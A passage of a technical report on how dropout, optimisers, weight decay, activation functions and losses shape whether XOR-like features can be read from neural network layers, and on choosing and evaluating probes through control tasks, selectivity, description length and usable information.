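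To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the parity's single value with a label for each of the 16 combinations of its four inputs. Any function of those inputs is a weighted sum of the 16 labels, so the new measure includes every intermediate step that depends only on those inputs. When the network learned both features together, the gap remained large on this measure. When it learned the parity first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature scored slightly higher. Learning order and the variety of possible codes therefore account for most of the gap.

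However, the comparison favors the hard feature because the 16 labels also capture information about the inputs that the network doesn't use to compute the parity. Even before training, these labels explained more variance than the easy feature did.

### How dropout interacts with the optimiser

If learning order matters, dropout might widen the gap by delaying when the network learns the XOR. According to *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020), a pure interaction between two yes/no variables is a weighted XOR, and dropout slows the learning of interactions by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of variables involved. A network can detect an interaction only when dropout leaves all of the interaction's variables in place at once.

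Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the easy feature and the parity. They used seven optimisers and dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.25, and repeated each combination from ten random starts. Because some optimisers learn much faster than others, they measured the variance explained at several stages defined by the network's accuracy on the parity.

| Optimiser | Without dropout | With dropout, at 90–95% accuracy on the parity | With dropout, at convergence |
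|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, AdaGrad | Easy feature much stronger | Easy feature stronger | Easy feature stronger at 0.1; no successful training at 0.25 |
| Adam, AdamW, Fromage, Lion, RMSProp | Easy feature much stronger | Easy feature stronger | Gap gone or reversed at 0.1 or 0.25 |

With SGD and AdaGrad, moderate dropout narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance than the parity. With Adam, the parity explained slightly more variance at moderate dropout rates, but only at convergence, when further training no longer changed the results much. Before that, the easy feature still dominated, even though the networks already computed the parity well on new data.

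The noise that dropout adds to the outputs might explain part of this reversal, but the delay caused by dropout can't. Suppose every unit responds to both features, and the easy feature accounts for ten times as much of its variance. To compute the parity, the output layer has to combine units so that their responses to the easy feature cancel, and dropout disturbs the cancellation. By the noise formula in the previous section, ignoring constant activity, the noise variance is proportional to 1 + 10 = 11 in the parity output and to 1 + 1/10 = 1.1 in the easy output. If both features accounted for equal variance, it would be proportional to 2 in each output, for a total of 4 instead of 12.1. Dropout therefore favours more equal strengths, although the network could reduce the noise just as much by giving each feature its own half of the units.

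The optimisers also differ in the size of their steps late in training. SGD's steps shrink as the gradient does, and AdaGrad's shrink because it divides each step by a running total of past gradients. The other five rescale their steps to keep them at about the same size unless the learning rate falls, so they may go on rearranging a layer after accuracy has stopped improving. This would fit both the division between optimisers and the late timing, but Lampinen and colleagues did not test it. The pressure towards equal strengths also doesn't explain why the parity should become stronger than the easy feature.

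No such reversal appeared in transformers, the kind of network that most language models use. These took strings of letters as input and output eight features, including exact matches to a short sequence, matches in all letters but one, which resembles an XOR, and the parity of four matches. After training converged, with over 99% accuracy on new data, simpler features generally explained more variance near the output than complex ones, even with dropout.

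Lampinen and colleagues (2025) write that such biases "generally persist" under dropout and different optimisers. This fairly summarises the transformer results and the earlier stages of training, but it leaves out the reversal with Adam.

### When a weak feature becomes hard to read

These networks' linear output layer read the parity almost perfectly, whether the parity explained 5% of the variance or more than the easy feature did. Dropout can therefore greatly change how strongly a network represents an XOR without changing a good probe's accuracy.

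A probe's accuracy depends on the distance between the average activations for "yes" and "no", relative to the random scatter in the same direction. Suppose a layer has 64 activations and a total variance of 1, of which the easy feature explains 50% and the parity 5%, in perpendicular directions. If the other 45% is Gaussian scatter spread evenly over all directions, the best linear probe gets the parity wrong about 0.4% of the time. If extra noise doubles the scatter's standard deviation, the error rises to 9%, while a probe for the easy feature still makes almost no errors.

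A shortage of examples has a similar effect, especially in a wide layer. In a layer with 5,120 activations and the same ratio of distance to scatter, the best possible error is again 0.4%. A simple probe that estimates the two class averages from 200 examples and picks the nearer one is wrong about 11% of the time on the weak feature. Its error gets close to the minimum with 20,000 examples, whereas 200 are enough for the strong feature.

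Penalising the probe's weights can hide a weak feature completely. Let e be an easy feature and s a hard one, each +1 or −1, and let a layer have two activations:

x₁ = e + 0.3s and x₂ = e

The hard feature, s, explains only 4% of the variance, but (x₁ − x₂)/0.3 recovers it exactly, using weights of about 3.3 and −3.3 to cancel e. A probe that minimises its average squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights reads s perfectly when λ is below about 0.43. Above that, the penalty keeps the weights too small to cancel enough of e, so the probe's answers follow e and its accuracy on s drops to 50%. A probe trained to read e stays perfect at any λ.

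Researchers sometimes simplify activations before training a probe, which can remove a weak feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most, a network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the parity was at chance until they kept at least four directions. In networks that learned more easy features, the parity appeared in directions with even less variance.

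In another test, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a layer's activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The more reliable the two features were, the more both linear and nonlinear classifiers relied on the easy one. A probe for an XOR can likewise rely on an easier feature if that feature coincides with the XOR in the probe's training data.

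The 2025 paper therefore warns against treating variance as a measure of importance. But ignoring variance doesn't work either, because most directions in a layer may have no effect on the output. A network with two outputs, each a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, uses at most two of that layer's 64 dimensions. As an extreme example, the paper describes homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Such a system uses information at every step that an ordinary probe cannot practically read. There is no reason to expect ordinary networks to hide information this thoroughly, but the example shows that a system may use a feature even if the feature has low variance or a probe fails to find it.

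### How far this carries over to language models

Many language models are now trained without dropout, at least during pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict text. *Why dropout disappeared from modern LLMs*, by why-how, reports that Pythia's released settings put dropout at zero and that the first LLaMA paper does not mention it. Developers sometimes add dropout when fine-tuning a model for a particular use. The settings of closed models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are not public.

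Dropout during pretraining can't explain why a probe could partly read the XOR in Pythia-70m, and it is unlikely to explain Marks's near-perfect XOR probes on LLaMA-2-13B (both described in the second section).

The usual reason for omitting dropout is that language models see most of their training text only once, so they have little chance to memorise it. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, finds this convincing, but had thought that dropout was also valuable because it spreads knowledge over many weights, much as mandatory holidays at banks keep any one employee from becoming indispensable.

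A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues trained models the size of BERT-base, and Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with and without dropout in a single pass over the data. The models without dropout did as well as those with it, or better. "Early dropout", which applies dropout only in the first part of training, did worse than no dropout.

Liu and colleagues then tried to edit what the models had learned. MEND, which converts the gradient from a single correction into a change to the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. This would be expected if dropout spreads information over more weights, so that a single edit misses some copies. ReFT, which leaves the weights alone and learns a change to the hidden activations, worked equally well in both kinds of model, so there is no sign that dropout makes activations easier or harder to control. Neither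 method tests whether a probe can read an XOR, but pairs of models like these would be a good place to test this.

Layer dropout, which skips whole transformer blocks at random during training instead of setting single units to zero, may be returning. Across more than 2,400 training runs, with models of up to 3.9 billion parameters, *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) found settings that lowered the largest model's loss on new text while using 20% less training computation. The noise formula for single units doesn't apply to layer dropout. If one block computes an XOR that later blocks need, skipping that block removes the whole computation, so any useful redundancy would have to be between blocks.

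For models that do train with unit dropout, the results from before convergence are probably the better guide. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models on complex tasks to resemble the earlier stages of their experiments, because developers usually stop training before full convergence. In those stages, the easy feature dominated with every optimiser and at every dropout rate that allowed the network to learn. But their networks were small, their data was artificial, and the networks had to output every feature. LLaMA was not trained to output the XORs that Marks found in it, so their strength may depend on different factors.

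## Weight decay, activation functions and training losses

Even without dropout, developers must choose a weight decay, a loss and an activation function (the fixed nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies). Many different networks can fit the same data, and these choices help determine which one results from training, and therefore which XORs a probe can read.

### How weight decay chooses between solutions

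Suppose a ReLU unit has a list w of incoming weights and one outgoing weight v. Doubling w and halving v leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). It does change the penalty |w|² + v², which is smallest when |w| = |v| and then equals 2|w||v|. Once every unit has reached this balance, a network with one hidden layer has a total penalty of

2·(|w₁||v₁| + |w₂||v₂| + …)

Among networks that fit the data equally well, weight decay favours the one with the smallest total penalty. The table shows this total, calculated for this report, for three two-unit XOR solutions from earlier sections. Developers can apply the penalty to the weights alone or to both weights and biases.

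| Solution | Penalty on weights only | Penalty on weights and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Counting: ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Difference: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) | 5.7 | 7.9 |

Like dropout, weight decay disfavours the counting solution. Dropout does not favour either of the other two solutions, but weight decay favours the difference solution if its penalty includes the constants.

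Weight decay doesn't favor copies, though. If k copies replace a unit, each with w and v divided by √k, the output and the total penalty stay the same. Unlike the dropout penalty, weight decay also affects information that the output doesn't use. It shrinks every weight at every step, and nothing in the loss restores weights that serve only an unneeded feature. After long training, an unneeded XOR should therefore survive only if the weights behind it also do something useful. The XORs in *Compressed Computation* meet this condition, since that network trained with some weight decay and its XORs came from units it needed for other outputs.

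### An XOR in competition with a linear cue

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, studied a task that a network can solve either by computing an XOR or by reading a linear cue. It has four examples with three inputs each. The answer is the XOR of x and y, and the third input, z, gives the same answer on a scale set by Δ. (In this section, Δ is the size of the cue, not the interaction between two features.)

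| x | y | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | Δ | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Δ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −Δ | −1 |

If Δ is zero, this is ordinary XOR. If Δ is positive, however small, a linear rule on z gets every answer right.

The cue solution needs two hidden ReLU units, one that responds to positive z and one that responds to negative z. Both ignore x and y. The XOR solution has four kinds of unit, each with incoming weights that point at one of the examples. As long as Δ is below √2, each unit is active only for its own example.

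A ReLU unit is linear on the examples that activate it. Jarvis and colleagues used this to find out which solution a network learns, treating the network as a set of linear pathways that each learn only from their own examples. When the starting weights are very small, a pathway's learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s measures how strongly its inputs correlate with the answers. The value of s is the length of the vector found by multiplying each of the pathway's examples by its answer, adding up the results, and dividing by the total number of examples.

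In the cue solution, the pathway for positive answers learns from (1, −1, Δ) and (−1, 1, Δ). The x and y values cancel, leaving (0, 0, 2Δ)/4, so s = Δ/2. A pathway in the XOR solution learns from one example only, but nothing cancels, so s = √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two are equal when

2Δ = √(2 + Δ²), so Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82

The XOR solution is faster than the cue solution below this value and slower above it. Simulated networks with 128 hidden units closely followed the faster solution. A network can therefore learn the XOR even when a linear rule would be enough.

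In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) balanced the weights and calculated a weight penalty of 4/Δ for the cue solution and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the XOR solution. The penalties are equal at Δ = √(2/3), the same threshold as for learning speed. Weight decay favours the XOR solution below this threshold (at Δ = 0.5, the penalties are 8 for the cue and 5.3 for the XOR) and the cue solution above it (at Δ = 1, they are 4 and 4.6).

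This agreement is exact because each solution's penalty is 2/s, so the faster solution always has the smaller penalty. No other network of this type can have a smaller one. The products of the network's output and the right answer on the four examples must sum to 4. A unit with weights w and v can contribute at most |v||w| times the larger of 2Δ and √(2 + Δ²) to this sum. The penalty is therefore at least 8 divided by that larger number, and the better of the two solutions reaches this minimum.

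The theory of Jarvis and colleagues includes no weight penalty, so learning speed alone can produce the threshold. Weight decay should reinforce this effect, but we can't tell from the threshold's position which of the two caused it in a given network.

This result may differ from Hermann and Lampinen's because the task is smaller. Their networks preferred an easy feature even when the XOR was more reliable, but they were trained on hundreds of different examples, each with 32 input values, most of them irrelevant to the XOR. With only four examples, a network can learn an XOR by giving each example its own units. The threshold of 0.82 applies to this four-example task and is little guide to how strong a cue has to be in a larger one.

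### What a probe can read from each solution

A linear probe can read the XOR perfectly from either hidden layer, but what else it can read depends on the layer. The figures below are the best accuracy any probe can reach on balanced data.

| Property | Cue solution | XOR solution |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of x and y | 100% | 100% |
| x is positive | 50% | 100% |
| y is positive | 50% | 100% |
| Both are positive | 75% | 100% |

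The cue solution gives the same activations for both examples with the same answer, so a probe can't recover x or y from them. In the XOR solution, each example activates a different unit, so a linear probe can read any of the 16 yes/no functions of x and y.

A perfect score on the XOR therefore doesn't show that the network computed it. In this data the XOR and the cue always agree, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Reversing the sign of z in new test inputs separates them. The cue solution then gets every XOR wrong. The XOR solution's output becomes the right answer multiplied by

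(2 − 3Δ²) / (2 + Δ²)

which is positive when Δ is below √(2/3). The XOR solution thus passes this test over exactly the range in which networks tend to learn it.

Jarvis and colleagues also trained networks on a larger task, in which the right description of an object depended partly on one of three contexts. One group of units was active in every context. Each of the remaining groups was active in two contexts rather than only one, and other groups corrected the resulting errors. Sharing units in this way reduced the loss fastest, and networks shared more when they had more contexts or more hidden layers. Because an object's effect on the shared units depends on the context, sharing could make XORs of object properties and contexts readable as a by-product, though Jarvis and colleagues didn't train probes for them.

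### Tanh and ReLU keep different information

The activation function influences how much information a layer keeps beyond what its task requires. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) compared ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They trained networks with one hidden layer to divide four clusters of inputs into two classes of two clusters each.

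A parameter δ set how easily a linear rule could separate the classes. At δ = 1 all four clusters were equally far apart, so a linear rule could separate any two of them from the other two. At δ = 0 the clusters were at the corners of a square, and each class held two opposite corners, which is full XOR.

At δ = 1, tanh and ReLU networks both learned the task. The hidden layers of the tanh networks came to reflect mainly the classes, while those of the ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the inputs. In both, linear probes for divisions of the clusters that the networks had not learned were accurate at first. During training, the probes' accuracy rose in the ReLU networks and fell in the tanh networks.

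The cause is the rule for updating a unit's incoming weights, in which each example changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the activation function at the unit's current input. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so a unit learns only from examples that already activate it. If the unit happens to respond more strongly to one cluster at the start, training increases that difference. Tanh has a small slope at both extremes, so a cluster that already drives a unit strongly has little further effect on its weights, and the unit's response to the other cluster in the same class grows to a similar strength. When Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, so that it also levelled off at both ends, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks.

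As δ fell from 1, tanh networks kept discarding the arrangement of the inputs until δ was close to zero, while ReLU networks changed gradually. This difference largely disappeared on full XOR, where the two classes have the same average input, so no single direction of incoming weights favours either class. Units in both kinds of network instead became sensitive to differences between clusters of the same class. Such a layer keeps those clusters apart, so the basic features should remain readable along with the XOR.

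In another experiment, Alleman and colleagues trained networks on two outputs, one for each of two basic features, but not on their XOR. The tanh layers again followed the structure of the outputs more closely than the ReLU layers did. If a layer matches two yes/no outputs exactly, its average activations for the four output combinations form a square, and a linear probe can't score above 75% on the XOR. In the ReLU networks, about half the units became selective mainly for one of the four input clusters, which can make the XOR readable. Because the clusters had random positions, the XOR was already linearly readable from the inputs. The ReLU networks mostly preserved it and did not have to create it.

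Adding noise to the training inputs made tanh networks more like ReLU networks. The difference between the two also appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in image classifiers, although its size varied. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that levels off on only one side. By the same reasoning, GELU should preserve unneeded XORs about as well as ReLU does, but Alleman and colleagues did not test it.

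### Training losses and what they discard

The broadest comparison of losses is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers image classifiers from before large language models became widespread. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, with eight networks for each of nine losses and regularisers. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the last hidden layer to classify images from eight other datasets, including foods, birds, cars and flowers.

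The baseline loss was softmax cross-entropy, which turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to one and penalises a low probability for the right class. Label smoothing modifies this loss by moving a little of the target probability from the right class to all the others. The dropout condition used dropout only on the last hidden layer.

| Loss or regulariser | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Linear probes, average of eight datasets | Linear probes, cars |
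|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 76% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 74% | 54.8% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.46 | 74% | 54.7% |
| Extra weight decay on the output layer | 77.7% | 0.57 | 72% | 50.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 66% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 48% | 15.3% |

Class separation is one minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images, where distance depends only on the angle between activations. Images of the same class were on average 65% as far apart as images in general with softmax cross-entropy, and 15% as far apart with squared error. Networks that separated their own classes more had layers that were less useful for other classes.

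Kornblith and colleagues confirmed this by varying only the temperature of cosine softmax, a loss that compares only the directions of activations and output weights. When they raised the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 and the probes' accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%.

None of these probes tested an XOR, but the finding should extend to any feature that varies within a class and doesn't help identify the class. The choice of loss should make little difference to probes on earlier layers, though, because networks with different losses had similar activations except in roughly the last third of their layers. Retraining the whole network on the new images removed most of the gap, leaving average accuracies between 85.1% and 86.4%.

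Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, reached a similar result with newer networks, including vision transformers. They studied neural collapse, in which all the inputs in a class develop nearly the same activations. In one network, linear probes for eight other datasets had an average error of 42% on a less collapsed layer and 66% on a more collapsed one. Softmax cross-entropy beat squared error by 17.7 percentage points. Group normalisation, which rescales activations using one image at a time, beat batch normalisation, which uses averages over many images, by 10.1 points. Accuracy on the networks' original task was almost the same with either normalisation.

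Two theoretical papers link this collapse to weight decay. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves that it occurs in wide networks, and *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) studies deeper architectures.

However, collapse does not always remove an XOR. In full collapse, the class averages are all equally far apart. If a network is trained to sort inputs into four classes, one for each combination of a and b, these averages form a regular tetrahedron. A linear probe can then read the XOR as easily as a or b, and each of the three explains a third of the variance between classes. If the same network is instead trained on separate yes/no labels for a and b, the averages for the four combinations form a square in a layer that matches its outputs, and a linear probe cannot read the XOR.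 The format of the training labels may therefore matter as much as the strength of the regularisation.

The image findings do not fully apply to language models. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters at different levels of weight decay. At every layer, linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles generally became more accurate as weight decay increased. In the image classifiers, extra weight decay on the output layer had made probes worse.

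The two results are compatible if the effect of weight decay depends on whether a feature helps with the training task. Sentiment and topic help a language model predict the next word, whereas the make of a car does little to help a model classify ImageNet images. In Kutluozen and colleagues' small networks, weight decay also increased the share of variation that belonged to the coordinates the task required. An arbitrary XOR, such as that of "Alice" and "not", is more like the make of a car. Han and colleagues didn't probe for any XOR, so it is still unknown whether weight decay weakens such features in language models.

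### Whether linear readers force linear codes

A network's architecture may also favour linear codes. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers need linear codes because important parts of them read activations linearly. Attention heads use a fixed matrix to copy information from one word to another, and another matrix turns the final activations into a score for each possible next word. If one of these matrices computes a feature as a weighted sum w·h of the activations h, two texts with the same value of the feature must have the same w·h, so the difference between their activations must be at right angles to w. The feature therefore has the same direction in every text.

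The proof is sound but assumes much of what it seems to establish, because its definition covers only features that a linear reader can decode. It doesn't show that a transformer reads all its features linearly. Earlier proofs that language models represent concepts linearly have a related limit. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that they apply only to the last layer.

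Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded when some random starting weights led the model to develop a regular circular code, so models with a nonlinear output can learn a linear code but don't have to.

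XOR-shaped codes fit this pattern. In BlueDot's puzzle network, the ReLU units of the next layer could read country from a code even though no linear probe could. Transformers also have nonlinear readers in their MLPs, the blocks of hidden units that follow attention. Attention scores may be another reader, because they multiply activations from two words. If each word carries a feature written as +1 or −1, the product is −1 exactly when only one word has the feature. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in this way may not follow their rule.

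A feature doesn't need a linear code to be copied linearly. An attention head could copy the puzzle network's food axis from one word to another without decoding country, and an MLP at the new position could then decode country from that axis.

It is less clear how much transformers rely on such nonlinear reading. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaced MLPs in GPT-2 models with linear approximations and found that most of the MLPs' computation was close to linear. Removing the nonlinearity at four layers even improved performance. The nonlinearity mattered in a small share of cases, which depended on the context, not on the word the MLP was processing. Those cases could include XOR-shaped codes, but the result suggests that GPT-2 does not usually store information this way.

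A transformer can compute an XOR in one layer, in a form that linear probes can read, when its task requires it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small transformers on a rule that sets each cell in a row to the parity of itself and its two neighbours. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the neighbours' values but did no better than chance on the parity. After the second layer, they read the parity with 98.4% accuracy.

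A network's code can also appear nonlinear because of the label a researcher chooses, as in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. According to the survey, linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% in the middle layers. A piece is black when exactly one of two things is true: it belongs to the player about to move, or White is about to move. Colour is thus an XOR of ownership and turn, and the network represented ownership linearly. When a linear probe fails, the reason may be that the researcher's label is an XOR involving a more basic feature that the network does represent linearly.

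### The training choices compared

The table covers XORs specifically, and an empty cell means that no study described so far has measured the effect.

| Training choice | XORs the task requires | Unneeded XORs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Still readable at the output if the network learns the task; can explain more variance after long training with Adam | Probably harder to read, since networks keep less irrelevant information | Direct for required XORs, indirect for unneeded ones; small networks |
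| Weight decay | Favours the XOR over a linear cue when Δ < √(2/3) | | Exact calculation for one four-example task |
| Tanh instead of ReLU | Little difference on full XOR | Harder to read | Good for small networks, with similar geometry in image classifiers |
| Squared error or label smoothing instead of plain softmax cross-entropy | | | Good for other unneeded features in image classifiers; none for XORs |
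| Linear output layer | Linearly readable in the last hidden layer | | Follows from the architecture |

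## Choosing, training and checking a small probe

A linear probe can miss a feature that the network uses, as it does for country in BlueDot's puzzle. A stronger probe avoids this error but may compute the XOR itself from the two basic features, in which case its success doesn't show that the network computed the XOR.

Two hidden units are enough for that. Suppose a layer of 64 units represents only a and b, and two weighted sums of its activations, r and s, equal a and b. A probe with two ReLU units can then output

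ReLU(r + s) − 2·ReLU(r + s − 1)

This is the counting solution from the first section, now implemented by the probe. It gets the XOR right for every input, even though the network never combined the two features. On balanced data, a linear probe on the same layer can't exceed 75% accuracy.

A linear probe tests whether the layers before it have already combined a and b, while a small nonlinear probe tests whether one more hidden layer could combine them. Both scores are worth reporting for an XOR. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the choice of probe should follow from the research goal. They point out that most steps between layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe poorly imitates how the next layer reads the activations.

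A stronger probe can also help explain a linear probe's failure. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) describes a linear probe on a frozen image model that did much worse on high-intensity examples than on moderate ones. A two-layer probe and a small transformer had the same problem, so the linear probe's simplicity was not the cause. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports ten combinations of model and task in which steering worked but the model's own output matrix could not read the answer from the hidden layer. A two-layer probe recovered the answer in five of them.

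### Coefficients and sample size

The number of coefficients is a rough measure of what a probe can fit. For a layer with n units:

| Probe | Formula | 64 units | 5,120 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n + 1 | 65 | 5,121 |
| Two hidden ReLU units | 2n + 5 | 133 | 10,245 |
| Sixteen hidden ReLU units | 16n + 33 | 1,057 | 81,953 |
| Full quadratic | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 2,145 | 13,114,881 |
| Quadratic on eight principal components | 45 | 45 | 45 |

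Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most. The count of 45 coefficients in the last row excludes the numbers that define the probe's eight directions, because a researcher finds those directions without using the labels. This probe may miss a weak XOR that lies outside them.

Reading the parity of three features requires a polynomial probe of degree three, which has 47,905 coefficients on 64 units according to Lee and Kondor's general formula. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trains a single high-degree polynomial probe on a language model's activations and evaluates only as many of its terms as needed, so one training run gives probes of increasing degree.

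Cover's 1965 theorem relates these counts to the number of training examples. Unless the examples line up in some special way, a linear rule with k coefficients can fit every possible labelling of k examples, and half of all labellings of 2k examples. The theorem also applies to quadratic probes, which are linear in the squares and products of the activations. The 45-coefficient probe can therefore fit half of all labellings of 90 examples. The same is true of the linear probe at 130 examples and the full quadratic probe at 4,290.

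With 1,000 training examples, a full quadratic probe on 64 units can therefore fit random labels perfectly, while a linear probe almost certainly cannot. The quadratic probe's training accuracy is then worthless as evidence, and its test accuracy will also suffer unless the researcher constrains the probe. For probes with hidden units, the number of coefficients is only a rough guide to overfitting, but a probe with 1,057 coefficients is likely to overfit a few hundred examples.

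### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from the structure of the activations. They studied ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. In their control task, every distinct word had a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined

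selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Dropout in the probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | 0.4 | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | None | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 0.4 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | None | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

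The large probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorising. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably fix this. Based on the noise formula in the section on dropout, this may be because a probe with 1,000 hidden units can spread each answer over many of them, so dropout has little effect. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units worked much better.

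Weight decay in the probe helped at some settings, but the right amount was hard to find. On a harder task, predicting which word in the sentence each word depends on, weight decay raised the selectivity of a probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. Training on fewer sentences made probes more selective for parts of speech, but on the harder task it reduced accuracy too much.

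Selectivity is less useful for an XOR, because a probe can compute an XOR without memorising anything. If the control task gives each text a random label, any probe scores about 50% on it for new texts. On the layer that holds only a and b, the two-unit probe scores 100% on the XOR, so its selectivity is 50 points, the maximum, even though the probe itself combined the features. The linear probe's selectivity is at most 25 points. Giving random labels to the four combinations of a and b doesn't help either, since a linear probe can learn 14 of the 16 possible labellings.

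Two papers also raise more general objections. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, note that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a layer holds no information about random labels. Its prompting-based probe scored 74% on the control task, so it looked like the least selective probe, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

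Selectivity can also provide little information beyond the raw score. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked probes through the training of two Pythia models and found that the control scores hardly changed, so for many tasks the selectivity curve was just the raw curve shifted up or down. In tasks where the training and test sets shared no word sequences, the control scores were negative, so selectivity was higher than the raw score.

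### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use bits to measure the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the message needs. The message must also account for the probe itself, and there are two ways to do this.

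The online code sends the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block:

L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations)

The sum covers all later labels, and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

In a made-up example, we train the same small nonlinear probe on two layers, using 800 labels for a balanced XOR. One layer has a clear direction for the XOR, and the other represents only a and b, so there the probe has to learn to combine them.

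| Labels sent | Clear XOR direction, bits per label | Only a and b, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Next 100 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Next 200 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Last 400 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **170 bits** | **360 bits** |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. The probe becomes accurate on both layers, but it needs more examples when it has to compute the XOR itself.

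The variational code instead charges for the probe's weights directly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, because weights that need less precision are cheaper to send:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activations)]

Here α is the weight distribution agreed in advance, β is the weight distribution after training, and KL measures in bits how far β has moved from α. The expectation E averages over weights drawn from β. Training with this loss also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need.

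Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's lowest layer, a standard probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code was longer for the random tags (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits). Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, while ranking them by code length never did. At the next layer, the variational method kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

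For XORs, code length has an advantage over selectivity because it can reflect the extra examples a probe needs to combine two features, a and b. But a short code doesn't prove that the network combined them, since a two-unit probe itself takes few bits to describe. The useful baseline is the code length for a layer that holds only a and b.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of probe part of the definition of information. For a permitted family of probes V, activations X and label Y,

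I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss, −log₂ p(Y | X), that any probe in V can reach. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without the activations, which is one bit for a balanced XOR. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

The following values are an original calculation for a balanced XOR:

| Permitted probes | Layer with only a and b | Layer with a clear XOR direction |
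|---|---|---|
| Logistic linear probe | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear cut-off with a free choice of probability on each side | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Two ReLU units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Any function | 1 bit | 1 bit |

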